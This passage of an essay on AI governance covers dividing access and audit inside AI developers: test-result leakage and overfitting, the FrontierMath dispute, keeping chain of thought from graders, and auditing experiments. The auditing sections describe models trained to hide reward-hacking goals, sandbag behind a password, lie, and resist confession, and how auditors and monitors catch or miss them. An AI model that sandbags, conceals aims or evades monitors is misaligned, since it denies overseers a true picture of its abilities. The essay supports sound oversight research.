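A company can at least make a theft hard to hide by treating editing the access log as a fourth permission, alongside preparing the copy, approving it and opening the route, and requiring k = 3 for the full set. In the first assignment above, Ana prepares the copy and opens the route, Ben approves, and a fourth employee, Dev, is the only one who can alter the log. Ana and Ben can still take the weights together, but they cannot erase the record without recruiting Dev. The record does not recover the weights,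 but it will identify Ana and Ben afterwards, which deters people who expect to stay more than people who plan to flee.

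## Keeping tests and results from the team being tested

An access log can show that Ana copied the weights, but it helps much less when a training team learns too much about a safety test, because the only visible effect is a higher score. Audit results therefore need separate access rules. Larkmoor already keeps its test plans from the training team, but engineers can use detailed scores, as well as the questions, to tune a model to the test. A pass gained either way is poor evidence of how the model will handle questions outside the test.

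Seeing test results can lead a team to make its model's score misleading, even if no one is dishonest. Suppose an engineer sees that a model failed six questions about forged prescriptions. She adds training examples about forged prescriptions, which is her job, and the score goes up. But the testers meant those six questions to represent all kinds of fraud, and the model may be no better at the others.

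### Passing by luck

A team can also spoil a test without seeing a single question, if it sees enough scores. Say Larkmoor has a safety test of 400 questions, and its model would handle exactly half of all such questions correctly. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays from the true rate by chance, is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025,

or 2.5 percentage points. One version of the model, tested once, will usually score between 45 and 55 per cent.

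Now suppose the team trains 100 equally good versions that differ only in trivial settings, and tests them all. The highest of 100 independent scores averages about 2.5 standard errors above the true rate, so the best version will score about 56 per cent, six points too high. If the pass mark is 55 per cent, each version has about a 2.5 per cent chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 92 per cent. The team can submit the highest-scoring version in good faith, even though it would score only about 50 per cent on 400 new questions.

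Six points is probably too high for real models. Versions of the same model share most of their training, so they tend to fail the same questions. If three quarters of the variance in their scores is shared, the winner's lucky margin over the average version halves, to about three points. A test of 1,600 questions would also halve it.

An auditor who knows that the team tried 100 versions can raise the pass mark to compensate. The mark has to rise from 55 to roughly 58 per cent to keep the chance that any version passes by luck at about 5 per cent. The auditor therefore needs a record of every test run, including unreported ones.

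### Rationing the answers

That correction works only if the team chose its 100 versions before seeing any scores. In practice, engineers look at one result and then decide what to try next. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) tried to keep a held-out test reliable under such repeated, adaptive use. They describe a simulation by the statistician David Freedman, in which an analyst picks the variables that seem related to an outcome and then uses the same data to fit a model to them. The model shows significant relationships even when none exist.

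With a reusable holdout, the analyst works freely on an open dataset but can reach the held-out data only through a program that limits what each reply reveals. In one version, Thresholdout, the analyst submits something to measure, such as a model's accuracy, and the program compares its average on the open data with its average on the held-out data. If the two are close, the analyst receives only a one-bit confirmation. If they are far apart, the analyst receives the held-out average with calibrated random noise added. The analyst then learns that the model has overfitted (it does better on the data used to tune it than on other data), but gets too little detail to tune it to the held-out items.

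With n held-out items, the number of queries the program can safely answer grows exponentially with n, as long as the number of queries that expose overfitting grows no faster than n². Queries that confirm a result therefore do little to wear out the test, which is used up mainly by queries that expose overfitting.

Dwork and colleagues also describe SparseValidate, which answers yes-or-no questions such as whether accuracy has reached the pass mark. Their argument is that if the replies so far total k bits, the analyst could have seen at most 2ᵏ different sets of replies. So if an analysis chosen in advance would mislead with probability β, one chosen using those replies misleads with probability at most 2ᵏβ.

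If β is one in a million, ten pass-or-fail replies raise the risk to at most about one in a thousand, because they allow 1,024 possible sequences. A 400-question test has 401 possible scores, so ten exact scores allow about 10²⁶ sequences. The bound then guarantees nothing, although the team may still not have overfitted. Replies also reveal less when most of them are predictable. If a team asks 100 pass-or-fail questions and at most three replies are failures, there are 166,751 possible sequences instead of about 10³⁰.

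A later proposal, *The Generic Holdout* (2018), limits replies about the held-out data to yes or no. Scientists form their hypotheses on an open "exploration set" and use the held-out data only to confirm them before publication.

These guarantees apply only partly to AI testing. The guarantees for Thresholdout require the test items to be independent random draws from one population, whereas safety testers often write questions by hand and produce several variants of the same idea. Four hundred questions built from 20 templates may behave more like 20 independent questions. The theorems also cover only what leaks through the replies. When an outside evaluator tests a model on the developer's own servers, the questions pass through machines that the developer controls, and anyone who can read the stored queries can read the test. Larkmoor has to restrict its training team's access to those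 records as strictly as it restricts access to the test plans.

### The FrontierMath dispute

The best-known recent argument over who could see a test concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished maths problems made by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2 per cent, up from about 2 per cent for earlier models. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see much of it (The Decoder, *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*). The dispute began with a forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*.

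Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (January 2025) states that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and had the statements and solutions to all but a planned held-out set. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share them. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly, which it received only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch to tell the contributing mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor, but many of them did not know. Epoch admitted that it should have been more systematic and transparent with them.

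In reply to the forum post, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. A company can keep such a promise and still choose among versions of a model by their FrontierMath scores, which is how Larkmoor's lucky version passed. OpenAI denied that FrontierMath data had guided the development of o1 or o3 at all, a broader assurance that would cover selection too. Outsiders had no way to check either assurance, so the critics had a point even without proof of misuse.

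A held-out problem set would have made it possible to check, but it was not ready. Besiroglu's reply mentioned a set that OpenAI had not seen, and readers assumed it already existed. Elliot Glazer, who led the project, corrected them, as *bruce's Shortform* pointed out on another forum. Epoch's clarification described an unfinished set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions. This is weaker protection than withholding both, because a company with the statements could pay mathematicians to solve the problems.

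Epoch later withheld more. When it tested GPT-5.4, OpenAI had the statements of all 290 problems in the three easier tiers and the solutions to 237 of them, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In the hardest tier, Tier 4, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions, and Epoch withheld the other 20. This split lets anyone compare a model's results on problems its developer could see with its results on the withheld problems. The Tier 4 figures below also draw on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

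| OpenAI model | Solved, of 28 problems OpenAI could see | Solved, of 20 held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | 3 (11%) | 5 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 (18%) | 10 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 (25%) | 11 (55%) |

The middle column is lower all three times, whereas it should be higher if OpenAI's access had inflated these scores. This is mildly reassuring, although the held-out problems may be easier. On the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, solving 52 per cent of them and 42 per cent of the rest. The smaller group has only 53 problems, so the standard error of that difference is about 7.5 points and a 10-point gap is unremarkable. Epoch AI found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant. A held-out set this small could reveal gross contamination but probably not a modest advantage.

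Since the dispute, OpenAI has kept its exclusive access to a subset of FrontierMath, including in the corrected version that Epoch AI released in June 2026. That version has 338 problems, 43 of them in Tier 4. The update addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. Some of those errors may have lasted longer because the problems were secret and fewer people could check them.

First Proof, a challenge from February 2026, avoided privileged access by running only once. Eleven mathematicians set ten unpublished research problems and kept the solutions encrypted until a fixed date. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that OpenAI at first thought at least five of its proofs were probably correct, then six, and that mathematicians soon found possible holes in one of those. Human experts had worked alongside the models, although the rules barred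 people from supplying mathematical ideas. Encryption protected the answers but could not show who had done the work. With only ten problems, the standard error is also large, at about 16 percentage points for a true score of 50 per cent.

### Hiding the reasoning from the grader

Developers face a similar problem in reinforcement learning, where the pressure for higher scores comes from the training process itself. A model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one of its guidelines is that automated graders should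 not see the model's chain of thought.

The chain of thought serves here as the held-out test. Safety staff read it for signs of planned misbehaviour. If the grader reads it too, training rewards reasoning that looks good to the grader, and clean-looking reasoning stops being independent evidence of good behaviour. OpenAI therefore recommends that graders score the work without seeing the reasoning. A separate monitoring system would watch for misbehaviour during the run, alert a person on call, and pause the run if necessary. OpenAI also recommends write-once storage for transcripts, so that nobody can alter them before an investigation.

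The separation has a drawback, because a grader that can't see the reasoning may reward a correct answer that the model reached by an unacceptable route. The monitor may catch the problem, but if engineers retrain the model after every alert and stop when the alerts stop, they are selecting on the monitor just as Larkmoor's team selected on its 400 questions. A developer could limit this by logging each round of retraining and keeping a second monitor for the final check.

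OpenAI calls these guidelines initial, and they cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. Publishing them also doesn't prove that every run follows them. There is some evidence that the chain of thought is worth protecting. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scales used at the time did not appear to make models meaningfully harder to monitor. However, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale.

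### What engineers may see, and when

Engineers object that they can't fix problems they aren't allowed to see. FrontierMath's errors show that this objection is serious, because a team told only that its model failed might spend weeks retraining it to match a wrong answer key. The team also can't tell whether the model gave dangerous advice or merely crashed the test software.

Staged disclosure answers most of this objection. While the team is still changing the model, it learns only whether each version passed or failed. If a version fails, the testers can also name the type of failure, from a short list they wrote beforehand. The team reads the full transcripts once the company has permanently stopped training that version.

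The testers should ration the middle stage because the bound from the counting argument weakens with each reply. Each reply is either a pass or one of seven types of failure, so three replies allow 512 sequences, which raises a one-in-a-million risk to at most about one in 2,000. Ten replies allow more than a billion sequences, and the bound no longer limits the risk. Larkmoor could report pass or fail on every version but name the type of failure for only two or three.

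Engineers can do most of their repairs on open practice questions, which they may study freely. *The Generic Holdout* similarly separates exploring from confirming. When a version fails on forged documents, for example, the testers write new practice questions on that topic, and the engineers try to reproduce the failure there. If they can't, someone outside both teams should check the held-out questions for mistakes.

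Releasing full transcripts exposes the questions in them, so the next version needs new ones. Writing new questions is affordable when they are short and factual but expensive for a benchmark like FrontierMath, where a typical problem takes a specialist hours to solve and the hardest take days. Testers can save money by releasing only a sample of the transcripts and retiring only the questions in that sample. If Larkmoor's testers retire 40 of their 400 questions, the standard error on the other 360 rises only from 2.5 to about 2.6 points.

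An emergency has to override staging. If a transcript shows that a model has reached a real system outside the test, the security team needs the transcript at once, even if sharing it ruins the test. In ordinary cases, staging causes delay, which will be a problem for a company close to a launch. The case for staging comes from statistical theory rather than from trials inside developers, so the number of stages and the length of the list are matters of judgement.

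### Who needs the unfiltered results

It makes sense to withhold detail from people who can tune the model in response, but people who have to judge the model need all of it. Safety evaluators need the raw transcripts to check that the scoring is right, and internal auditors need them to compare what happened with what the company reported. The board committee needs to know about failed runs and how many versions the team tested. If it hears only that a model scored 56 per cent against a pass mark of 55, it cannot know that the team tested 99 other versions before putting this one forward.

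Some redaction of dangerous detail is reasonable even for the board, but the person who redacts should have no stake in the launch and should mark what is missing. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms between OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research, which let OpenAI ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The same rule would suit internal reports.

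Managers should not be the board's only source of test results, even when they are honest. Each manager shortens the report for the next, and a finding that looks minor to a product manager may matter to a director. If a report passes through three managers and each passes on 80 per cent of the serious findings, about 51 per cent reach the board (0.8³). If the testers also report directly to the board, and their report independently includes 80 per cent of the serious findings, the board misses only about 10 per cent (0.49 × 0.2). Internal audit's direct line to the board can provide this second route, as can the unredacted reports from outside evaluators that go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

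Directors should also read the findings before management's explanation. Researchers at Oxford and the non-profit SaferAI describe a similar problem in code review, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026). An AI agent submits code with its own account of what it did and why, and reviewers who read that account tend to accept it, which makes their review less independent. A director who reads the launch manager's summary first is in much the same position.

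Unfiltered results are of little use to people who cannot act on them. The same researchers found that the public record names a role that can approve a model's temporary use before an audit is finished, but no role that can withdraw the approval. A company may have given someone that job without announcing it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage of development to the next, and says the board's committee may oversee the resulting decisions. To oversee them well, the committee needs the findings behind each one. Managers can attach a separate response that explains the context and proposes a remedy, but they should not be able to edit the findings.

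## Experiments on auditors' access and independence

Even when a board receives unedited findings, it depends on auditors who can find problems and have no reason to leave them out. Researchers have tested auditors' ability to find problems mainly by planting flaws in AI models and giving auditors different kinds of access to look for them. A large trial at polluting factories in India tested how auditors' incentives affect what they report.

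### The case for deeper access

Most outside audits of leading models have relied on black-box access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued that this leaves too much hidden. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so testers have to guess which ones matter and easily miss rare failures such as backdoors. Auditors with access to the model's gradients can search for harmful inputs directly. If they can also fine-tune the model, they may bring out abilities it doesn't normally show.

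Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning source code, training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. They call white-box access without a copy of the weights "de facto white-box" access.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, took a milder position. They argued that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, and that it has the advantage of showing how the system would behave in practice. They left open when an auditor needs more. Both papers treat queries as necessary and differ mainly in emphasis. Neither measures how much an auditor gains from each extra permission, which a developer would want to know because each one also adds a way for the developer's secrets to leak.

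### Four teams and one hidden objective

Marks and co-authors published an early test in March 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. One team trained a model to pursue reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring) and then to conceal that aim. Four other teams investigated the model without knowing its aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed.

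This result fits Casper and colleagues' argument but is only weak evidence for it. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access. If auditors succeed 75 per cent of the time with deep access and 35 per cent of the time without it, an experiment would need about 20 teams in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level.

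The comparison also can't separate the effect of access to the weights from that of access to the training data, because the unsuccessful team had neither. Larkmoor gives its outside evaluator no copy of the weights and only a list of the dangerous topics in the training data. If access to the training data made the difference, Larkmoor could improve its audits by sharing that data, without giving the evaluator access to the weights.

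### A team that got more access halfway

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) changed the access of a single team. A model sandbags when it conceals its true abilities during a test. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The researchers could use the password to prove that these two models had the ability. The other three performed normally but could have odd habits that made them look suspicious.

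A blue team of three or four people then had to identify the sandbaggers. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, small classifiers used to detect signs of deception in a model's activations. It judged one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and flagging all three harmless models.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 worked examples. It found the sandbagger it had missed but still judged only two of the five models correctly, the same score it would have got by flagging every model.

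The training worked much better than that score suggests. A single correct worked example brought out the full ability of every sandbagging model. But the training sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This may not matter much for a release decision, because a company mostly needs to know what its model can do. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging. De facto white-box access is enough for it, so an evaluator doesn't need a copy of the weights.

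The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger in the first phase, but they also raised false alarms. The team found their results hard to trust and relied too heavily on transcripts and prompts instead. Auditors may therefore get little use from the access they are given.

The comparison between the two phases is confounded because the team had already spent 160 hours on the same models before the second phase, although nobody had told it how well it had done. With one team and one underlying model, the game can show that permission to train made a particular discovery possible, but not how often that would happen.

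### Replacing the human teams

Human teams are hard to study because they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues instead used an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. They taught Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They used two methods to teach each behaviour and then two methods to train the model not to confess, which produced 56 models.

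The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and ended each run with ten guesses at the model's hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess matched. The table shows how the success rate changed when the agent had tools beyond ordinary chat.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a second AI model writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
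| The model writes the user's side of the conversation, with the same help | 53.2% |
| The auditor writes the start of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three tools without the help | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changes to the model's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession.

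One hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. On one model with this behaviour, ordinary chat exposed it in only one run out of 16. A white-box tool that breaks activations down into recognisable topics raised this to eight, and another white-box tool raised it to 14, but two of the black-box tools, with the second model's help, reached 15. Another hidden behaviour was giving researchers from Anthropic nothing but praise. No white-box tool helped expose it, but the tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation exposed it in 15 runs out of 16 on one model and 14 on another.

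"Black-box" includes many kinds of access here, so these results count less against Casper and colleagues than they seem to. None of the three best tools reveals anything about the model's internals, yet evaluators can't use any of them if a developer offers only a chat window. The results are a good argument for first granting the permissions those tools need.

The agent also used its tools badly. It never tried raw text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The changes meant to make a model more honest often made it report faults it didn't have, and the agent then wasted time on them. A more capable investigator might well learn more from the model's internals, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents may need less help.

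More material can also make an audit look more thorough than it is. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026), AI-written reports cited an average of 10.13 pieces of evidence when the auditor had white-box material and 3.87 without it. When the researchers shuffled the white-box material so that it no longer matched the case, the reports still cited 9.65 pieces. Reviewers rated those reports less correct, on average, than reports written without white-box material, a problem that a director who judges audits by their number of citations would have missed.

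### Planted flaws and natural ones

In all these experiments the researchers planted the flaw, because otherwise they couldn't have known whether the auditor was right. Planted flaws may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas a flaw that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out.

These tests may also be unusually hard, because Taylor and colleagues' red team tried to fool the auditors, as a malicious developer might, whereas nobody is working to hide a flaw that arises by accident. A model that sandbagged on its own initiative might reveal this in its chain of thought, or it might adapt to the auditors' methods and be harder to catch.

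AuditBench gives some idea of how much the planting method matters. Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. This 29-point gap is larger than the 22.5 points the agent gained from its best tool. None of these success rates measures the chance of finding a natural flaw in a new model.

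### When queries are enough

Queries work much better on small models. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to audit 32 models that predict how stroke patients will fare from 25 facts about each patient. They had planted one flaw in each of 24 of the models. Some of the flawed models underestimated one group's risk by 1.0 in log-odds, enough to lower a predicted risk of 50 per cent to 27 per cent.

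Using only queries, GPT-6 Astra audited 24 models three times each and found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs. It found 23 of the flaws in all three runs and missed the other one in all three, so repeating the audit with the same auditor caught nothing new. This is a common-cause failure, and it suggests that a developer who wants a second opinion should ask a different auditor.

The auditor also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 that a program could check, 60 per cent failed the test that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of those were real but small irregularities, but 15 per cent of all the checkable reports described something that was not in the model, so someone has to sort through the list. A short script written for the purpose found all 24 flaws, although the people who wrote it knew which kinds of flaw to look for.

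Liu and Yang tried white-box access on only two models, and it barely changed how accurately the auditor described them. These models had just 25 inputs, so flaws were much easier to find than in a language model, which might misbehave only after one particular sentence.

### Trading access for queries

Goyal and colleagues asked whether auditors could make up for limited access to a model's internals with more queries or computing power. They varied the level of access (ℓ), the number of queries or transcripts (n), and the size of the auditor's detection program (p), which stood for computing power. For each combination, they measured the best audit performance they could achieve, P(ℓ, n, p). A curve joining combinations with equal performance shows how much of one resource can replace another. If an auditor does as well with shallow access and many queries as with deep access and few, extra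 queries can make up for the shallower access.

They tried this on three tasks. The first was to estimate a fairness gap, which is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

Δ = |E[f(x) | a = 1] − E[f(x) | a = 0]|,

where f(x) is the prediction for person x, and a says which group the person belongs to. The second was to detect a developer who answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The third was to detect lies told by a language model.

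The table gives scores for the second and third tasks as AUROC, the chance that the program rates a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Models audited | Effect of deeper access | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Reduces the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Reduces the error by 0.04 to 0.10, except with very small programs |
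| Substituted answers | 1,500 small classifiers | Raises the average score from 0.50 to about 0.69 | None if the auditor sees only predictions; otherwise helps up to about 100 queries per model |
| Lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | The first internal layer adds 0.13 on average, later ones 0.01 or less | Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts adds 0.17 without internal layers, 0.06 with them |

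The fairness result makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs. An auditor who can see those outputs has the right kind of information and just needs more of it.

For detecting lies, access to a single internal layer made up for having far fewer transcripts. A program with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internals scored 0.90, while one with 100 transcripts and one layer scored 0.92. With both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts, it scored 0.98. A developer could reasonably offer auditors one layer and refuse the rest, although in Mistral, one of the four models, deeper layers kept providing more information.

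These scores fell sharply on types of lies the programs had not been trained on. Goyal and colleagues trained the programs on models instructed to deceive. With all the data and full access, the programs averaged 0.99 on that type of lie and 0.67 on new types. On one new type, they did no better than guessing for two of the models, and deeper access made the results slightly worse. A developer that tested a lie detector only on lies it had instructed models to tell could badly overestimate how well the detector works.

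The published curves also reflect some luck, because each point shows the best of 64 runs, chosen by its score on the test data. Larkmoor's training team used much the same method to pass its safety test. Goyal and colleagues also publish averages, which are a safer guide. Their programs learned from thousands of correctly labelled examples, which an auditor of a new model would rarely have. The results could also understate what auditors can achieve, since a better auditing method might do more with the same resources.

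On this evidence, Casper and colleagues were right about some audits but not others. It would be hard to defend a rule giving white-box access to all auditors or to none. A more practical approach, based on least privilege, would be for the developer to grant each permission for a named task that needs it.

Refusing access does the most harm in the task of spotting substituted answers, where an auditor who could see only the model's predictions scored 0.50 however many queries it made. An auditor therefore needs to see inside the model unless it can trust the company to answer honestly. Deeper access does not help, however, if the auditor would prefer not to report what it finds.

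### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court in the Indian state of Gujarat ordered plants with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules were fairly strict on paper. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. A firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

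The reports were still unreliable. Plants told researchers they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors had evidently not taken all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. They took all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions and randomly assigned 233 to the new system. The other 240 continued to hire their own auditors.

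Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it. The auditor received 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever it reported. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 per cent of the measurements without warning the plant. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's figures matched these repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

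Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report that the researchers wrote for a funder, gives figures for airborne particles. Under the old system, 73 per cent of audit readings fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with only 19 per cent of readings in the repeat checks. Under the new system, the figures were 39 per cent for audits and 14 per cent for repeat checks, so the auditors were more honest but still not completely honest.

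The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. The effect remained when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems. The same auditors told the truth more often when the plant couldn't choose or pay them. The change of incentives made a large difference in Gujarat, although some psychologists had argued that auditors who are deeply involved with a client cannot stay impartial however hard they try. A developer that relies on hiring auditors of good character should probably pay more attention to who can dismiss them.

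Extra inspections had less effect. In a second experiment, the researchers roughly doubled government inspections at some plants, from two a year to four. Inspectors cited these plants for more violations, but pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations in the preliminary analysis in Duflo and colleagues' report for the funder, too little to distinguish from no effect. The researchers thought this was because several steps still separated an inspection from a penalty. More testing is unlikely to change a company's behaviour if nobody acts on the results.

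### A package of four reforms

Because every plant in the new system got all the reforms, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depended on one another. If plants could still have chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still have helped auditors win business, despite the repeat checks. Without repeat checks, an auditor could have taken both the higher fee and a bribe. If the fee had not covered the cost of measuring pollution, even a randomly assigned auditor would have been tempted to invent the figures. The researchers also found some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy in the second year helped further, but this evidence did not come from random assignment.

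The experiment did not test any of the four reforms on its own, so it is not evidence that a company could adopt just one and get the same results. This applies to any evaluators whom a developer picks and pays, whether they are embedded in the developer or outside it.

Repeat checks would also deter less in AI, where audits are rare. If each reading has a 20 per cent chance of being checked again, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one rechecked. At the same rate, an evaluator who slants the results of two model audits a year has only a 36 per cent chance. With so few audits, it would make sense to repeat all of them, at least in part.

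A repeat check also needs a right answer to compare with. Two laboratories that measure emissions from the same chimney should get similar figures, but two competent teams can easily disagree about whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Paying auditors for accuracy could then reward them for agreeing with whoever does the repeat check. It would work better for the parts of an audit that have definite answers, such as whether the reported score matches the transcripts.

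Random assignment requires a supply of qualified auditors willing to take any client. Gujarat had at least 34 audit firms working in each year of the trial. With a pool of three or four AI evaluators, a developer would have a good chance of being assigned the one it would have chosen anyway, although it still couldn't dismiss that evaluator for an unwelcome report.

The trial also provides little direct evidence about audit teams inside a company, whose members all work for the organisation they check. The nearest evidence that Duflo and colleagues mention is a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang of a single credit rating agency. The agency had one team that rated complex debt securities for paying clients and another that monitored the ratings internally. Although both teams had the same employer, the monitoring team, which was further from the clients, made more accurate judgements. The size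 of the disagreement between the teams also predicted later downgrades. The agency did not assign staff to the teams at random, so the monitors may have been more accurate because they were better analysts.

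## Designs for dividing access and audit inside a company

A monitoring team like the rating agency's can be useful from inside a company, but someone has to decide whom it reports to and what it may look at. Researchers have produced fairly detailed designs for both. Developers have published less about their own arrangements, and outsiders have checked only part of what they say.

### Schuett's case for internal audit

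*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argued that AI developers should set up an internal audit team that reports to the board instead of to management. This team would be the third line in the Institute of Internal Auditors' three lines model. When Schuett revised the paper in 2024, he knew of no frontier developer that had such a team. He relied on public information, so a company may have had one without announcing it, or under another name.

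His argument starts with the board. Most non-executive directors work part-time and learn about the company from its executives, who may tell them what they seem to want to hear. A chief risk officer can report how large the risks are, but the directors also need to know how far to trust that report. The head of internal audit can tell them, for example, that the method behind it is flawed.

Safety tests are one of Schuett's main examples. A company may never test for some dangerous ability, or its laboratory results may be a poor guide to real use. The people who build a model often run the tests during training, and they have reasons to play down a worrying result. A test of behaviour could also miss a model that deceives its testers. He suggests that auditors examine how the company chose its tests, try to predict later results from earlier ones, and challenge biased interpretations when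 staff discuss the scores.

Joining those discussions could make auditors less independent, since they might later have to judge an interpretation they had argued for. They would do better to send their objections to the board in writing and leave the decision to the testers.

Schuett also wants auditors to check whether a company follows its own safety framework. At the time, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all committed the companies to pause if safeguards fell short. A pause is expensive, so the staff involved have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. Auditors could also receive reports from whistleblowers, although Schuett accepts that this is not a typical audit role. For example, an engineer whose manager threatens to fire her could go to the auditors without taking sensitive information outside the company.

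He acknowledges three drawbacks. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws that took weeks or months more to fix. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent. Few people know both auditing and AI, so a company could easily hire a team that can't recognise a bad test.

Studies in other industries link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. Well-run companies are probably also more willing to pay for good auditors, so the auditors' own effect may be smaller than these links suggest.

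### What to audit, who does it, and how often

Schuett left open how a developer should set up such a team. Gomez and colleagues identified four choices in setting one up: what the team audits, who staffs it, how often it works, and what it may see. They distinguished three levels of audit for the first choice. The ratings below are their judgements, not measurements.

| Level | What auditors examine | How fast findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
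|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities, refusals, safety filters | Fast | High | High |
| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring, incident response | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Board oversight, release decisions, escalation | Slowly | Low | Low |

Each level of audit has gaps. A model audit does not help prevent theft of the weights. A system audit can show whether the company would notice a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards) but not how often jailbreaks succeed. Governance audits are cheap, but a company can pass one with a structure that works only on paper. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit bureau Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, yet it left a known vulnerability unpatched and attackers used it.

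Access controls are a sensible place to start because they belong mainly to the system level. Ordinary IT auditors already know how to examine permissions and logs, so a developer does not have to wait for one of the few auditors who also understand frontier models.

A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Its own auditors work within its existing security and learn how staff behave in practice, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but sensitive information has to leave the company, and the firm may also want to sell the company consulting work.

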